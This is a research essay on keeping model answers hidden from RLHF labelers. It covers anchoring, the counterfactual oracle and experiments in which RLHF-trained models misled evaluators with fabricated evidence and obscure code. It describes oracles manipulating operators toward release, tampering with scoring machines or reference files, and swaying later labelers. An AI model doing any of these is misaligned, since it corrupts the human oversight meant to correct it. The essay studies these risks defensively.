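# Reference answers written by labelers who never see model outputs

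## How a model's answers can shape the labels used to train it

A reference answer is a person's answer to a question that the developers of an AI model use as the target or standard for the model's answer. Labelers are the people who write reference answers or who rate or rank answers, and the answers, ratings and rankings they produce are labels. An unexposed labeler does this work without having seen how the model being trained answered the same question.

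Hiding model outputs from labelers guards against a feedback loop in which a model's answers influence the labels used to train it. Developers repeatedly retrain AI assistants on human judgments, many of them about text the assistant produced. A labeler who reads a fluent, confident answer may write something closer to it than she would have written alone, or may prefer it because it sounds confident. Her label then enters the training data. Because the answer helped produce the label, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the answer is good, and further training can favor answers that sway labelers over answers that are right. The formal argument for independent labels comes from work on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions.

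### How developers train an assistant

A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may go on to ask for the capital of Germany (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Post-training is everything developers then do to turn such a model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe, which OpenAI used to build its InstructGPT model in the following order.

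In supervised fine-tuning, the first step, a labeler receives a prompt and writes the answer the assistant should give (a demonstration). Training then adjusts the model to reproduce that answer token by token. InstructGPT's dataset for this step had about 13,000 prompts.

Labelers then read several of the model's outputs for one prompt and say which they prefer. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine outputs at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs to compare per prompt. They did this for about 33,000 prompts.

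The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and puts out a single score *r*(*x*, *y*). For each pair, training minimizes

−log σ( *r*(*x*, preferred answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores thus stands for the log odds that a labeler would prefer one answer to the other. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means that the reward model predicts a preference about 88% of the time.

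In the last step, reinforcement learning, the assistant answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from its fine-tuned starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts in this step, none of which had human labels. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

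Current training methods have more stages. Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, and also describes a newer kind of reinforcement learning that bases the reward on a check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Demonstrations, comparisons and reward models are still used alongside it.

### Where labelers meet the model's output

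In the original form of the demonstration step, labelers don't see the model's answers, because they have only the prompt. For Llama 2, Meta's open model of 2023, the annotators also wrote the prompts, as examples of the data in *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) show. But the term "human-written" is also used more broadly. The documentation of Scale AI, a company that sells training data, describes a fine-tuning task as a prompt, a model response and a human-written response, with a special mark for cases where someone has rewritten the model's response. A labeler who rewrites a response sees the model's answer from the start.

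*onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes editing a pre-filled model answer and ranking as the two mainstream ways of labeling. In the paper's own tool, the annotator reads until the first wrong token and replaces it, and the model continues from there. In the answers that annotators accepted during production use, the model generated 97.0% of the tokens, people typed 0.9%, and the rest came from lists of alternatives that the model proposed. Such an answer has a person's approval, but it is hardly an independent record of what that person would have said. According to Lambert, text from stronger models has largely replaced human-written demonstrations, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems.

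Labelers who compare model outputs have to read them, even when the outputs are anonymous. In the guidelines printed in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators saw two reports side by side, named "Report 1" and "Report 2". Neutral names can stop an annotator from favoring a known brand, but the annotator still sees every argument, citation and turn of phrase, and can be persuaded by them. Some procedures combine comparison with writing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one for Meta's Llama 3 models in which annotators could edit the response they had just chosen, and the edited version then ranked above both originals.

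Labelers' earlier exposure to model answers still affects the scores a reward model gives. The reward model has learned which features of an answer persuaded labelers, and it rewards those features in answers that no person reads. An automatic check of a mathematics answer avoids this if whoever set the correct answer did not rely on the model.

### The protocol in two forms

In the stricter form of the safeguard, a person writes an answer from the question alone. The developers may then train the model to reproduce that reference answer, or withhold it and score the model's answers by how well they match it.

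In the other form, the labeler doesn't write a full answer but still makes judgments without seeing the trained model's responses. She can judge the question itself, such as whether a scan shows a fracture or whether a claim is true. She can also write a rubric, a list of criteria that another person or a program will later use to grade answers, or compare answers from other sources. For example, besides more than a million comparisons of their own, Touvron and colleagues list about as many from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. Comparisons from outside sources can teach a reward model what people value in an answer, but they include no judgments of the new model's answers.

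Medicine has a similar rule. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for studies of AI in orthopedics, recommends that researchers report whether the people who interpreted the reference standard were blind to the AI's output. Its stated reason is review bias, meaning that knowing one finding can affect how someone interprets another. The medical rule protects a measurement that researchers make once, but the stakes are somewhat different in post-training because the biased reading becomes the training target for the model's next version.

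### Three routes of exposure

Labelers can see a model's output on the question they are answering, on earlier questions, or through everyday use of AI. The basic protocol prevents only the first kind of exposure, and only if labelers follow the rules and don't, for example, paste the question into a public version of the assistant.

Labelers may be influenced by model outputs they saw on earlier questions. Ouyang and colleagues hired one team of about 40 contractors to write the demonstrations, compare outputs and carry out the main evaluations. A person who has ranked hundreds of outputs may well have picked up the model's habits of length, layout and tone before writing an answer. Lambert lists how repeated labeling shifts a person's preferences as an open question. Conversations make this exposure hard to prevent even in principle. The comparisons that Touvron and colleagues collected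 averaged 3.9 turns, and a user's third question often makes no sense without the model's first two replies. A labeler can write a reference answer without seeing the reply being judged, but may still have to read the replies before it.

The broadest way a model's answers can influence labels is through everyday use of AI tools. People who write reference answers also use these tools to search, study and draft letters, and may repeat phrasing and opinions they picked up from them. Some users also act as labelers without a contract, because applications now ask them during ordinary use which of two responses they prefer. To prevent this influence, a developer would have to find people who rarely use AI or rely on text written before it was common.

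### An example with numbers

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10, and a labeler working alone would write 10. The model's answer is 16, so the squared error, which is the square of the gap between answer and label, is 36. If the labeler sees the model's answer first, it may pull her label toward 16, an effect called anchoring. If her label moves 40% of the way, she writes 12.4 and the squared error falls to 12.96. If it moves 90% of the way, she writes 15.4 and the squared error falls to 0.36, a hundredth of the error against her independent label, even though the model's answer is still 16.

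A pull of 40% is realistic for advice in general. Psychologists measure the weight of advice as (*B* − *A*)/(*R* − *A*), where *A* is a person's first estimate, *R* the recommendation and *B* the final estimate. In the example this is 2.4/6, or 0.4. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average shifts of 32%, 37% and 48% for advisors whose description suggested low, neutral or high quality. But an average can hide a mixture of strategies, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out. For example, if four of ten labelers copy the model and six ignore it, the mean pull is also 40%.

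If anchoring has a fixed strength below 100%, repeated retraining still reduces the model's error. After the model is retrained on the label of 12.4, it answers 12.4, and the labeler, still drawn 40% of the way toward the model's answer, writes 10.96. The true error has fallen from 6 to 2.4 to 0.96, and each further round multiplies it by 0.4. With a pull of 90%, it takes 18 rounds instead of 2 to bring the error below 1. At 100%, the error stops shrinking because the label is always the same as the model's answer.

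*Performative Prediction* (2020) describes the general case of this effect, in which predictions change the outcomes they predict, as a traffic forecast changes the traffic. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, counts AI assistants among the examples and writes the average outcome as α*f*\* + β*h*, where *h* is the current model's prediction, *f*\* is a stable signal that does not depend on the model, and β is the strength of the feedback. In the example, *f*\* is 10, α is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Plain retraining converges geometrically to α*f*\*/(1 − β) whenever β lies between −1 and 1. Here that limit is 6/0.6, or 10, which is the labeler's own answer. Hardt also shows that two rounds are enough to work out a constant β. The model's answers fell by 3.6 and then by 1.44, a ratio of 0.4, and from this a developer could recover the 10 without hiding the model's answers from labelers.

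So a steady pull would be a nuisance that arithmetic can undo. The calculation fails once β changes from round to round, and the convergence result needs β to stay safely below 1. Reinforcement learning on exposed judgments puts pressure on exactly this quantity. Plain retraining takes each batch of labels as given and fits the model to them. When a labeler reads an answer and then scores it, the score depends on what the answer did to her. Write *w* for the pull, *m* for the model's answer and *h* now for what the labeler would have said alone, and the squared error becomes

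(1 − *w*)² (*m* − *h*)².

The model's answer can lower the squared error by moving closer to *h* or by raising *w*, its pull on the label. Suppose *h* is 10. A plain answer of 11 with a pull of 40% has a squared error of 0.36, and so does an answer of 16 with enough confident justification to raise the pull to 90%. Training that rewards a small error rewards both equally, and will reinforce whichever kind of answer the model finds more easily. This can happen without anyone intending it, including the model. If the labeler never sees the answer, *w* is zero and the two squared errors are 1 and 36.

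The numbers are invented to illustrate a mechanism. They are not evidence that any assistant has learned to increase its pull on labelers, and experiments would be needed to measure how much model answers influence real labelers.

### What the safeguard costs

The most obvious objection to having labelers write answers without seeing model outputs is the expense. Recognizing a good answer is far easier than writing one, which Lambert gives as a core reason why comparisons work so well. Even comparisons are expensive. In Lambert's example, a smaller contract with a data company costs around $500,000. Commercial pressure favors showing labelers more model output, since the model's draft saves labor. In a small trial with three annotators and 21 prompts, a tool from Yang and colleagues cut the median time per answer from 681 seconds with ordinary editing to 330.

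The labeler may also be worse than the model. If 16 were the correct answer in the same example and the labeler's 10 were the mistake, training on her independent label would pull a correct model 6 points off, while the anchored label of 12.4 would pull it only 3.6 points off. Keeping the model's influence out of the label also keeps out any correct information from the model that the labeler lacked. Lambert holds that models have become far better than people at writing answers, except on the hardest problems. If so, the labeler would usually be the worse of the two.

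The last drawback is that reference answers don't provide comparisons of the model's own outputs. Developers want on-policy data, made from the current outputs of the model in training, because a reward model is most accurate on the kind of text it was trained on. Touvron and colleagues therefore collected new comparisons from the latest version before each round of tuning, and warned that a reward model's accuracy can otherwise degrade quickly. Human writing is less like the model's own output. In the trial by Yang and colleagues, even answers that annotators had only edited by hand scored 36% higher than the model's own samples on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model. A reference answer gives the model an example of a good response, but when the model produces two flawed responses, the reference alone doesn't settle which is better, so a person or program still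 has to compare them.

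## The counterfactual oracle: learning only from questions where the model's answer stays hidden

If investors trust an AI system that predicts company profits, a high prediction brings in money and customers and a low one drives them away. A prediction is self-confirming if it comes true because people acted on it. As with exposed labels, training for accuracy then creates an incentive to influence readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), proposed a design called the counterfactual oracle, which removes this incentive and still rewards useful answers. They designed it for forecasting events, but the same reasoning applies to predicting what a person would write without having seen the model's answer.

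### How the design works

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about their oracle. It can only answer questions, but it is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of the answers open to it would eventually get its operators to release it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so an oracle that maximizes reward will give that answer. The operators could remove the incentive by always switching the oracle off, unrewarded, before they read anything, but an oracle that never earns a reward has no incentive to be right either. The counterfactual oracle therefore earns rewards on a small random share of questions, and on those questions nobody reads its answer:

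1. The operators ask about a quantity *F* that they can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months, and the oracle gives a prediction *o*.
2. With a small probability, a random event *E* occurs, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call erasure.
3. If *E* occurs, no person ever sees *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real value of *F*, and rewards the oracle according to how close the prediction was.
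4. If *E* doesn't occur, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and its episode (the period over which it collects reward) ends. Only then do people read the prediction.

The order of events in the last step is essential because the episode must end before anyone reads the answer. Nothing a reader does in response to a manipulative answer can then add to the oracle's reward.

The design works only for questions that the automatic system can score without anyone reading the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has a reason to answer well only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure and the result reaches the scoring system, so the quality of the answers people read depends on how carefully the hidden ones are scored.

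### Why the best answer is the forecast for a world without readers

The oracle's reward depends on a proper scoring rule, a formula *S*(*F*, *o*) that scores a prediction *o* against the real value *F*. The expected score is highest when *o* equals 𝔼(*F*), the expected value of *F*. A common example is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². Suppose a profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8. A prediction of 6 has a squared error of 4 in both cases. A prediction of 8 has a squared error of 0 or 16, which averages 8, so it scores worse.

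Any strictly convex, differentiable function *g* gives a proper scoring rule:

*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) *g*′(*o*).

Replacing *F* with 𝔼(*F*) gives the expected score, which is the height at 𝔼(*F*) of the tangent to *g* at *o*. A convex curve lies above its tangents, so the expected score can't exceed *g*(𝔼(*F*)), and it equals that value only when *o* = 𝔼(*F*). With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the score is the negative squared error plus *F*², and the *F*² term makes no difference as long as the prediction can't affect *F*.

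When people read the prediction, it can affect *F*, and the argument fails. Erasure repairs it. The counterfactual oracle's reward is

*R* = *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *I*_E is 1 if erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure:

𝔼(*R*) = *P*(*E*) · 𝔼(*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*).

Chance alone sets *P*(*E*), so the prediction can't change it. Nobody reads *o* when *E* occurs, so *F* doesn't depend on *o* in those cases. This leaves an ordinary forecasting problem, and the best prediction is *o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*), the expected value of *F* if nobody reads the answer. An answer that would persuade the operators to release the oracle gains nothing, because it can't persuade anyone unless it is read, and *I*_E is 0 whenever it is read.

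Answers that are read get a reward of 0, which is also the best possible score under negative squared error. A learning algorithm that used them as ordinary training examples would therefore treat them all as perfect. The simplest fix is to skip the training update on those questions.

### The experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units, and its only input was which company to predict. If nobody sees the prediction, company number *i* makes a base profit of 26 − *i*, which ranges from 25 down to 0. If people see it, the company makes 70% of its base profit plus 60% of whatever the network predicted.

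For a company with a base profit of 6, some possible predictions work out as follows.

| Prediction | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Error when people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 7.8 | 6 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 |

A prediction of 6 leads to an outcome of 7.8, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-confirming prediction is 10.5, the solution to *o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*.

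The network learned only from erased predictions, and its mean squared error fell to zero on these but not on the predictions that people read. A network that has learned the base profits exactly underpredicts by 30% of the base profit whenever people read its prediction. If all 26 companies come up equally often, its mean squared error on those predictions is about 19.1.

A developer who retrained the network on profits that followed predictions people had read would get a different result. For the company with a base profit of 6, the prediction would move from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, and eventually approach 10.5. Hardt's formula for retraining describes the same process. In the earlier example, a labeler with a steady pull of 40% led the model back to her own answer because the weights on her own view and on the model's answer added up to 100%. In the company example the weights add up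 to 130%, so retraining settles 75% above the base profit.

Whether 6 or 10.5 is the better answer depends on what the reader wants to know. 10.5 is more useful to an investor who wants to know next quarter's actual profit. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate in this sense because it predicts what would have happened without its forecast. That may be a real loss for a forecast, but developers collecting labels usually want the person's judgment without the model's influence.

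The experiment illustrates the arithmetic and little more. The network saw only a company's number and trained only on base profits, so it had no way to learn manipulation. The experiment therefore does not test whether a far more capable system would stop trying to influence its readers.

The company example is also mild because it has only one self-confirming prediction. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either forecast comes true, and accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. In another of their examples, announcing an 80% chance of outcome A makes that chance 80%, and announcing 30% makes it 30%. An oracle that maximizes its expected score will announce 80%, because an 80/20 split is easier to predict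 than a 70/30 one. Hudson and Treutlein worry about this because the most predictable futures may be very bad. The counterfactual oracle doesn't face this choice, because when its answer is hidden there is only one situation to predict.

### From profits to people's answers

The proof also holds when *F* is a person's answer to the question instead of a profit. The counterfactual oracle then predicts what an unexposed labeler would say. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes such a scheme in *Human in counterfactual loop*. Each time an automated system needs a human judgment, it flips a biased coin that lands heads, say, 0.001% of the time. On heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if asked and acts on that prediction. The system can't foresee how the coin will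 land, so it has to make the same prediction in both cases.

This makes careful human judgment practical, because one person can oversee many machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine made in seconds. Christiano points out that a group could take that person's place, or in the extreme case a whole democracy.

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares the scheme with ordinary machine learning. He defines counterfactual oversight as labeling a random subset of the data and training on it continuously. Any question may become a training example, and the choice comes after the system has responded. Random choice alone doesn't make the labels independent of the model's answers. Christiano also describes the learner as trying to do what an evaluator would rate highly, and an evaluator normally has to read a response to rate it, so her labels would be made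 after seeing the model's answers, even on randomly chosen questions.

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) recasts the counterfactual oracle as supervised learning that continues during use, with training examples drawn at random. In these terms, erasure means that the current question has become a training example. Dai adds the missing condition that the oracle must have no causal influence on the labeling. Its output has to stay in protected storage until the label is finished and the system is ready to compare the two. Labelers may still see the question. Dai notes that people usually take this condition for granted in supervised learning, and he thinks it should be stated explicitly.

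Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, gives the condition as an equation, for a version of the oracle that predicts the next in a series of observations and needs no reward. Applied to labels, the equation is

*P*(label | history, erasure, *o*) = *P*(label | history, erasure, *o*′)

for every label and any two answers *o* and *o*′. In other words, replacing the hidden answer with a different one leaves the probability of each label unchanged. The history includes the model's earlier answers, and the equation holds them fixed. A labeler who has picked up the model's habits from hundreds of earlier answers can therefore meet the condition, as long as she hasn't seen the current one.

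Armstrong also suggests estimating how manipulative a prediction might be by comparing the oracle's prediction given erasure with its prediction without that assumption. In the company example these would be 6 and 10.5. The measure works less well for labelers, because it detects influence only when that influence changes where the predictions settle. If a labeler always moves 40% of the way toward the model's answer, the only self-confirming answer is the one she would have given unaided, so the two predictions are identical even though the model's answers influence her.

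Answers in words need a different score from the squared error. For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke have the oracle name one answer and give its probability. If *g* is an increasing function, the oracle's best strategy is to name the most likely answer and give its true probability. For free text, developers already use a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. Supervised fine-tuning applies this rule to each token of a person's answer. Ordinary training on demonstrations therefore rewards a model for predicting what people write, and it also meets Dai's condition on labeling if the writers haven't seen the model's answers.

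### What random selection adds and what it costs

A fixed set of reference answers collected before a model goes into use can be just as independent as labels on live questions. Choosing training questions at random from live ones solves a different problem: the questions in a fixed set may not resemble the ones users later ask. Christiano says this can happen because the world changes, making old examples less relevant, or because the fixed set contains accidental patterns that don't hold elsewhere. For instance, a model might learn that long questions in the training set usually call for cautious answers. If the draw is random and the model can't tell which live questions it will pick, the questions the model trains on don't differ systematically from the rest.

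Hudson and Treutlein describe a further benefit of random erasure. Historical data contains no cases in which the model's own prediction affected the outcome. A model trained on it could learn to predict what happens when people read its answers or what happens when they don't, and either would fit the data equally well. This is the underspecification in their title. Random erasure supplies the missing cases by training the model on live questions whose answers people would normally have read, with outcomes from a world in which they didn't.

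The main drawback is the number of questions required. If the draw selects 1% of questions, collecting 10,000 labels takes a million questions. At Christiano's illustrative rate of 0.001%, it takes a billion. A popular assistant can receive a million questions quickly, but a specialist tool that gets 500 a day would need about five and a half years. At a rate of 10%, 100,000 questions are enough, but one user in ten gets no answer from the model and has to wait for a person or go without.

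Random selection also prevents the developer from limiting the questions to ones the available labelers understand, as they could with a fixed set. A random draw may pick a question about one country's tax law and then one about a rare disease. The developer needs a competent person for each, or the labels will be poor on the kinds of questions missing from the fixed set.

Rare questions remain a weak point. Christiano argues that a learner that behaves well on randomly chosen training data must also behave well in use, but his argument applies to the stream of questions as a whole. If one question in 100,000 triggers a serious failure, about nine in ten random samples of 10,000 questions will contain no such question.

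Christiano expects the full procedure to be overkill in most cases. He would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their training examples. He values the scheme more as evidence that a robust solution exists with tolerable overhead, which less demanding methods can approximate. For example, a developer could do most of the training on a fixed set of independent reference answers and use a small random sample of live questions to correct for changes.

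### Attacks on the scoring system

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic scoring. In the comments on Dai's post, Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected to this assumption because the score comes from a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle's output could in principle affect it. Turner argued that making the machine hard to attack has the same problem as keeping a dangerous system in a box, because the operators are still running a system that searches for ways to harm them.

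Dai replied that the risk should at least be much smaller than with a person who reads the output, because the system only has to store the answer, take a label that someone made independently, and compute a simple distance between the two. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the calculated distance between a given answer and a given label. It doesn't optimize for breaking into the scoring machine. A trained model might still develop a tendency to do so, but Christiano would treat that as a problem of inner alignment, which concerns whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on.

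This reply leaves a different difficulty, which Dai went on to explore. One model might try to bring its answer close to the label, while another tries to make the scoring machine report a small distance. As long as no attack occurs during training, the two behave identically, so they can't be told apart by their training scores. Dai then saw that even the first model, whose aim seems correct, could be dangerous, because it could reduce the distance by changing the label. A safe model would have to minimize the distance while acting as if it had no influence on the label, even where it did. Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent, and noted on his post that he had changed his mind about how much the design rules out.

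I would separate two risks here.

The objection matters most for a model that can operate a computer while it trains. If the model can open or overwrite the file that holds the reference answers, the answers aren't independent of the model, even if the labelers never saw its outputs. For a model that only produces text for a program to store and compare, the easier way to bias a label is still through the people who write it.

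### Influence from one question to the next

The proof also assumes that the oracle is myopic, meaning that it optimizes only for its reward on the current question. A model that also optimized for its scores on later questions could get around erasure, because people read nearly all of its answers. It could use those answers to bring labelers' views closer to its own, and so score higher when a later question becomes a training example.

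The participants in Dai's thread disagreed about how likely this is. Dai argued that gradient descent works against it, since the update for a single question leads away from parameters that lower the current score to raise later ones. Christiano added that most algorithms in use are known to optimize reward within an episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger (evhub) thought that models with longer-term aims could still emerge, because such aims may be simpler for training to find and because the boundary between episodes is blurred when actions in one can affect the next. Hudson and Treutlein consider it plausible that many training procedures produce myopic oracles by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it.

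The training method matters too. The commenter Ofer imagined an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged after each success and scrambles its parameters after each failure. Over a long enough run, this tends to produce a model whose behavior also makes its future successes more likely. Ofer later agreed that the argument doesn't carry over to gradient descent, but thought it might apply to evolutionary algorithms. Hubinger made a similar point about population-based training, in which developers train many versions of a model and keep the better ones. By the same logic, a developer who keeps whichever version scores best over a month of live questions could favor one whose answers sway the labelers, even if no labeler sees the model's answer to the question they're labeling.

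Even a perfectly myopic model can influence its labelers by accident, because erasure removes the incentive but not the labelers' exposure to earlier answers.

### Several oracles and repeated questions

Hiding one oracle's answer achieves little if people get a similar answer from another. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after erasing the first one's answer. If the first oracle can anticipate this, it does best by predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The operators wanted 𝔼(*F* | *E*₁, *E*₂), the forecast for a world in which both answers stay hidden, but they get 𝔼(*F* | *E*₁), which is conditioned only on the first answer being hidden.

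The company example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two oracles forecast the same profit, each with its own erasure, and the public reacts to whichever forecast it can see. When the first oracle's prediction is erased, people nearly always still see the second's, and the profit is 4.2 plus 60% of the second's prediction. The first oracle learns to predict that profit, and the second learns from the first in the same way. If both start by predicting 6, their predictions rise to 7.8, then 8.88, and end close to 10.5. Both oracles learn almost exactly the self-confirming prediction that the protocol was meant to prevent, even though both operators followed it.

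A participant in Dai's thread noted that groups building oracles independently will have this problem unless they coordinate their random draws. With a shared draw, both predictions disappear together and the forecast returns to 6. Competing companies would have to agree in advance to leave the same questions unanswered. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind both asking their oracles about semiconductor prices. They add that a single operator can cause the same problem unintentionally. People who don't get an answer will probably rephrase the question, and the new reply may reveal what the erasure was supposed to hide.

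For reference answers, the equivalent is a labeler who can't see one model's answer but consults another assistant. The harm depends on how strongly the assistant's answer influences the labeler. Suppose two models are each trained on labels from people who see the other model's answers. If labelers move 40% of the way toward whatever answer they see, both models still settle on the labelers' own view, as in the example with one model. If labelers copy the answer they see, the two models can agree on any answer, and the labels will match it.

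Hudson and Treutlein also consider stronger counterfactuals. An oracle could predict a world in which it doesn't exist, but people in that world would have a reason to build another one. It could instead predict a world in which nobody can build oracles. That would avoid the problem, but such a world would differ so much from the real one that some predictions would no longer be useful. There is also no known way to train for this, because although developers can hide the answer to a randomly chosen question, no random draw can produce a question from a world without oracles.

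### The limit set by the labeler

An oracle scored against real profits can become more accurate than any human forecaster, but one that predicts people's answers is scored against those answers. The proof guarantees the best prediction of the label, even when the label is wrong. In the earlier example, the correct answer was 16 and the labeler's independent answer was 10, so the counterfactual oracle earns its highest reward by answering 10.

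Christiano accepts this limit and sees some advantage in it. The predictor never needs superhuman ability, and if it predicts well, any failure is either a prediction error or one that would also have occurred with a person in charge. The answers can also be better than a person's everyday work, because the labeler can take hours, consult colleagues and work without pressure. A model that predicts such careful answers can give them to every user in seconds.

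Dai asks whether an oracle that only approximates human behavior might predict a human-like agent with different values. He also describes an oracle that predicts a hostile government or another AI system will take control of its training labels, and so gives answers that serve that future controller. Independent labeling doesn't address either problem. Partly for such reasons, Dai considers it wrong or misleading to call the design "both safe and useful", as Armstrong and O'Rourke do.

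Under squared error, the best prediction is the average of the answers that different people would give, so the oracle isn't strictly limited to the ability of a single labeler. If labelers' independent answers scatter evenly around the correct answer of 16, the oracle learns to predict 16, even though most of the labelers were wrong. If the labelers share a misconception that puts their answers near 10, more labels only make the oracle repeat it more reliably.

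## What seeing a model's answer does to human judgments

The case for hiding model answers from labelers depends on how much seeing those answers influences their judgments. If labelers nearly always noticed a model's errors, hiding its answers would cost money for little benefit. Experiments since 2024 have found large effects, at least when labelers are short of time or the question has no clear answer.

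### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training against a reward model built from human judgments. They then checked whether the training had made the models more accurate or only more convincing.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators through the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, after a trial phase that screened out people who blindly agreed with the model. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python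 program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The rewards used in training imitated human judgments. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied on similarly simple tests.

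| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly improved in any of the three setups. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators weren't facing harder questions. With the task-specific reward model, they ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for flipping a coin.

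The change happened because wrong answers had become harder to catch, not because evaluators were careless. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task with both versions of the model, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's evidence was more plausible and included statistics, and its arguments no longer supported one answer and then the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that evaluators found hard to read, so they had to rely on their own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the evaluator's first test.

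Wen and colleagues could detect all this only because people had determined the correct answers without the model. Three to five readers with no time limit had decided the answer to each reading question, and each programming problem came with an average of 34 human-written tests. A developer who had only the evaluators' verdicts would have seen approval rise by 6 to 14 points and concluded that the training had worked.

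In a further run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being right according to this answer key. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than before. This is the closest the study comes to testing independent labels. However, the key was also more accurate than the imitated judgments, so the benefit may come as much from its accuracy as from its independence. But the reward gave the reading model no credit for good explanations, and its explanations were so unconvincing that evaluators often chose "unsure".

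### A dispute about the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found that the training program had cut the reading model's passages too short. Another language model estimated that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was right.

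They then repaired the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read texts that long, and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while the original had stayed near 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or repair the other two setups. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

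Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators also lack the time to check everything. Chandna and colleagues replied that the paper never mentions this design choice. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions, but they doubt that the experiment measures how often ordinary training leads models to mislead people.

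I think the criticism doesn't undermine the human half of the experiment. Evaluators who had the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers once the arguments improved. But the experiment can't establish how readily normal training produces such arguments. The repaired run is evidence against a strict need for labels from people who never see model outputs, because a reward model based on ordinary human comparisons led to a more accurate model once the reward model was given the evidence. The danger of accepting wrong answers is greatest when the judge can't check them, and a labeler with three minutes and a long document can't check them much better than a reward model without access to the document.

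*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar split between approval and honesty with a different RLHF setup. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, while empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading half-truths all became more common on the Marketplace benchmark. These results describe the responses and don't show how much worse a person's judgment becomes after reading them.

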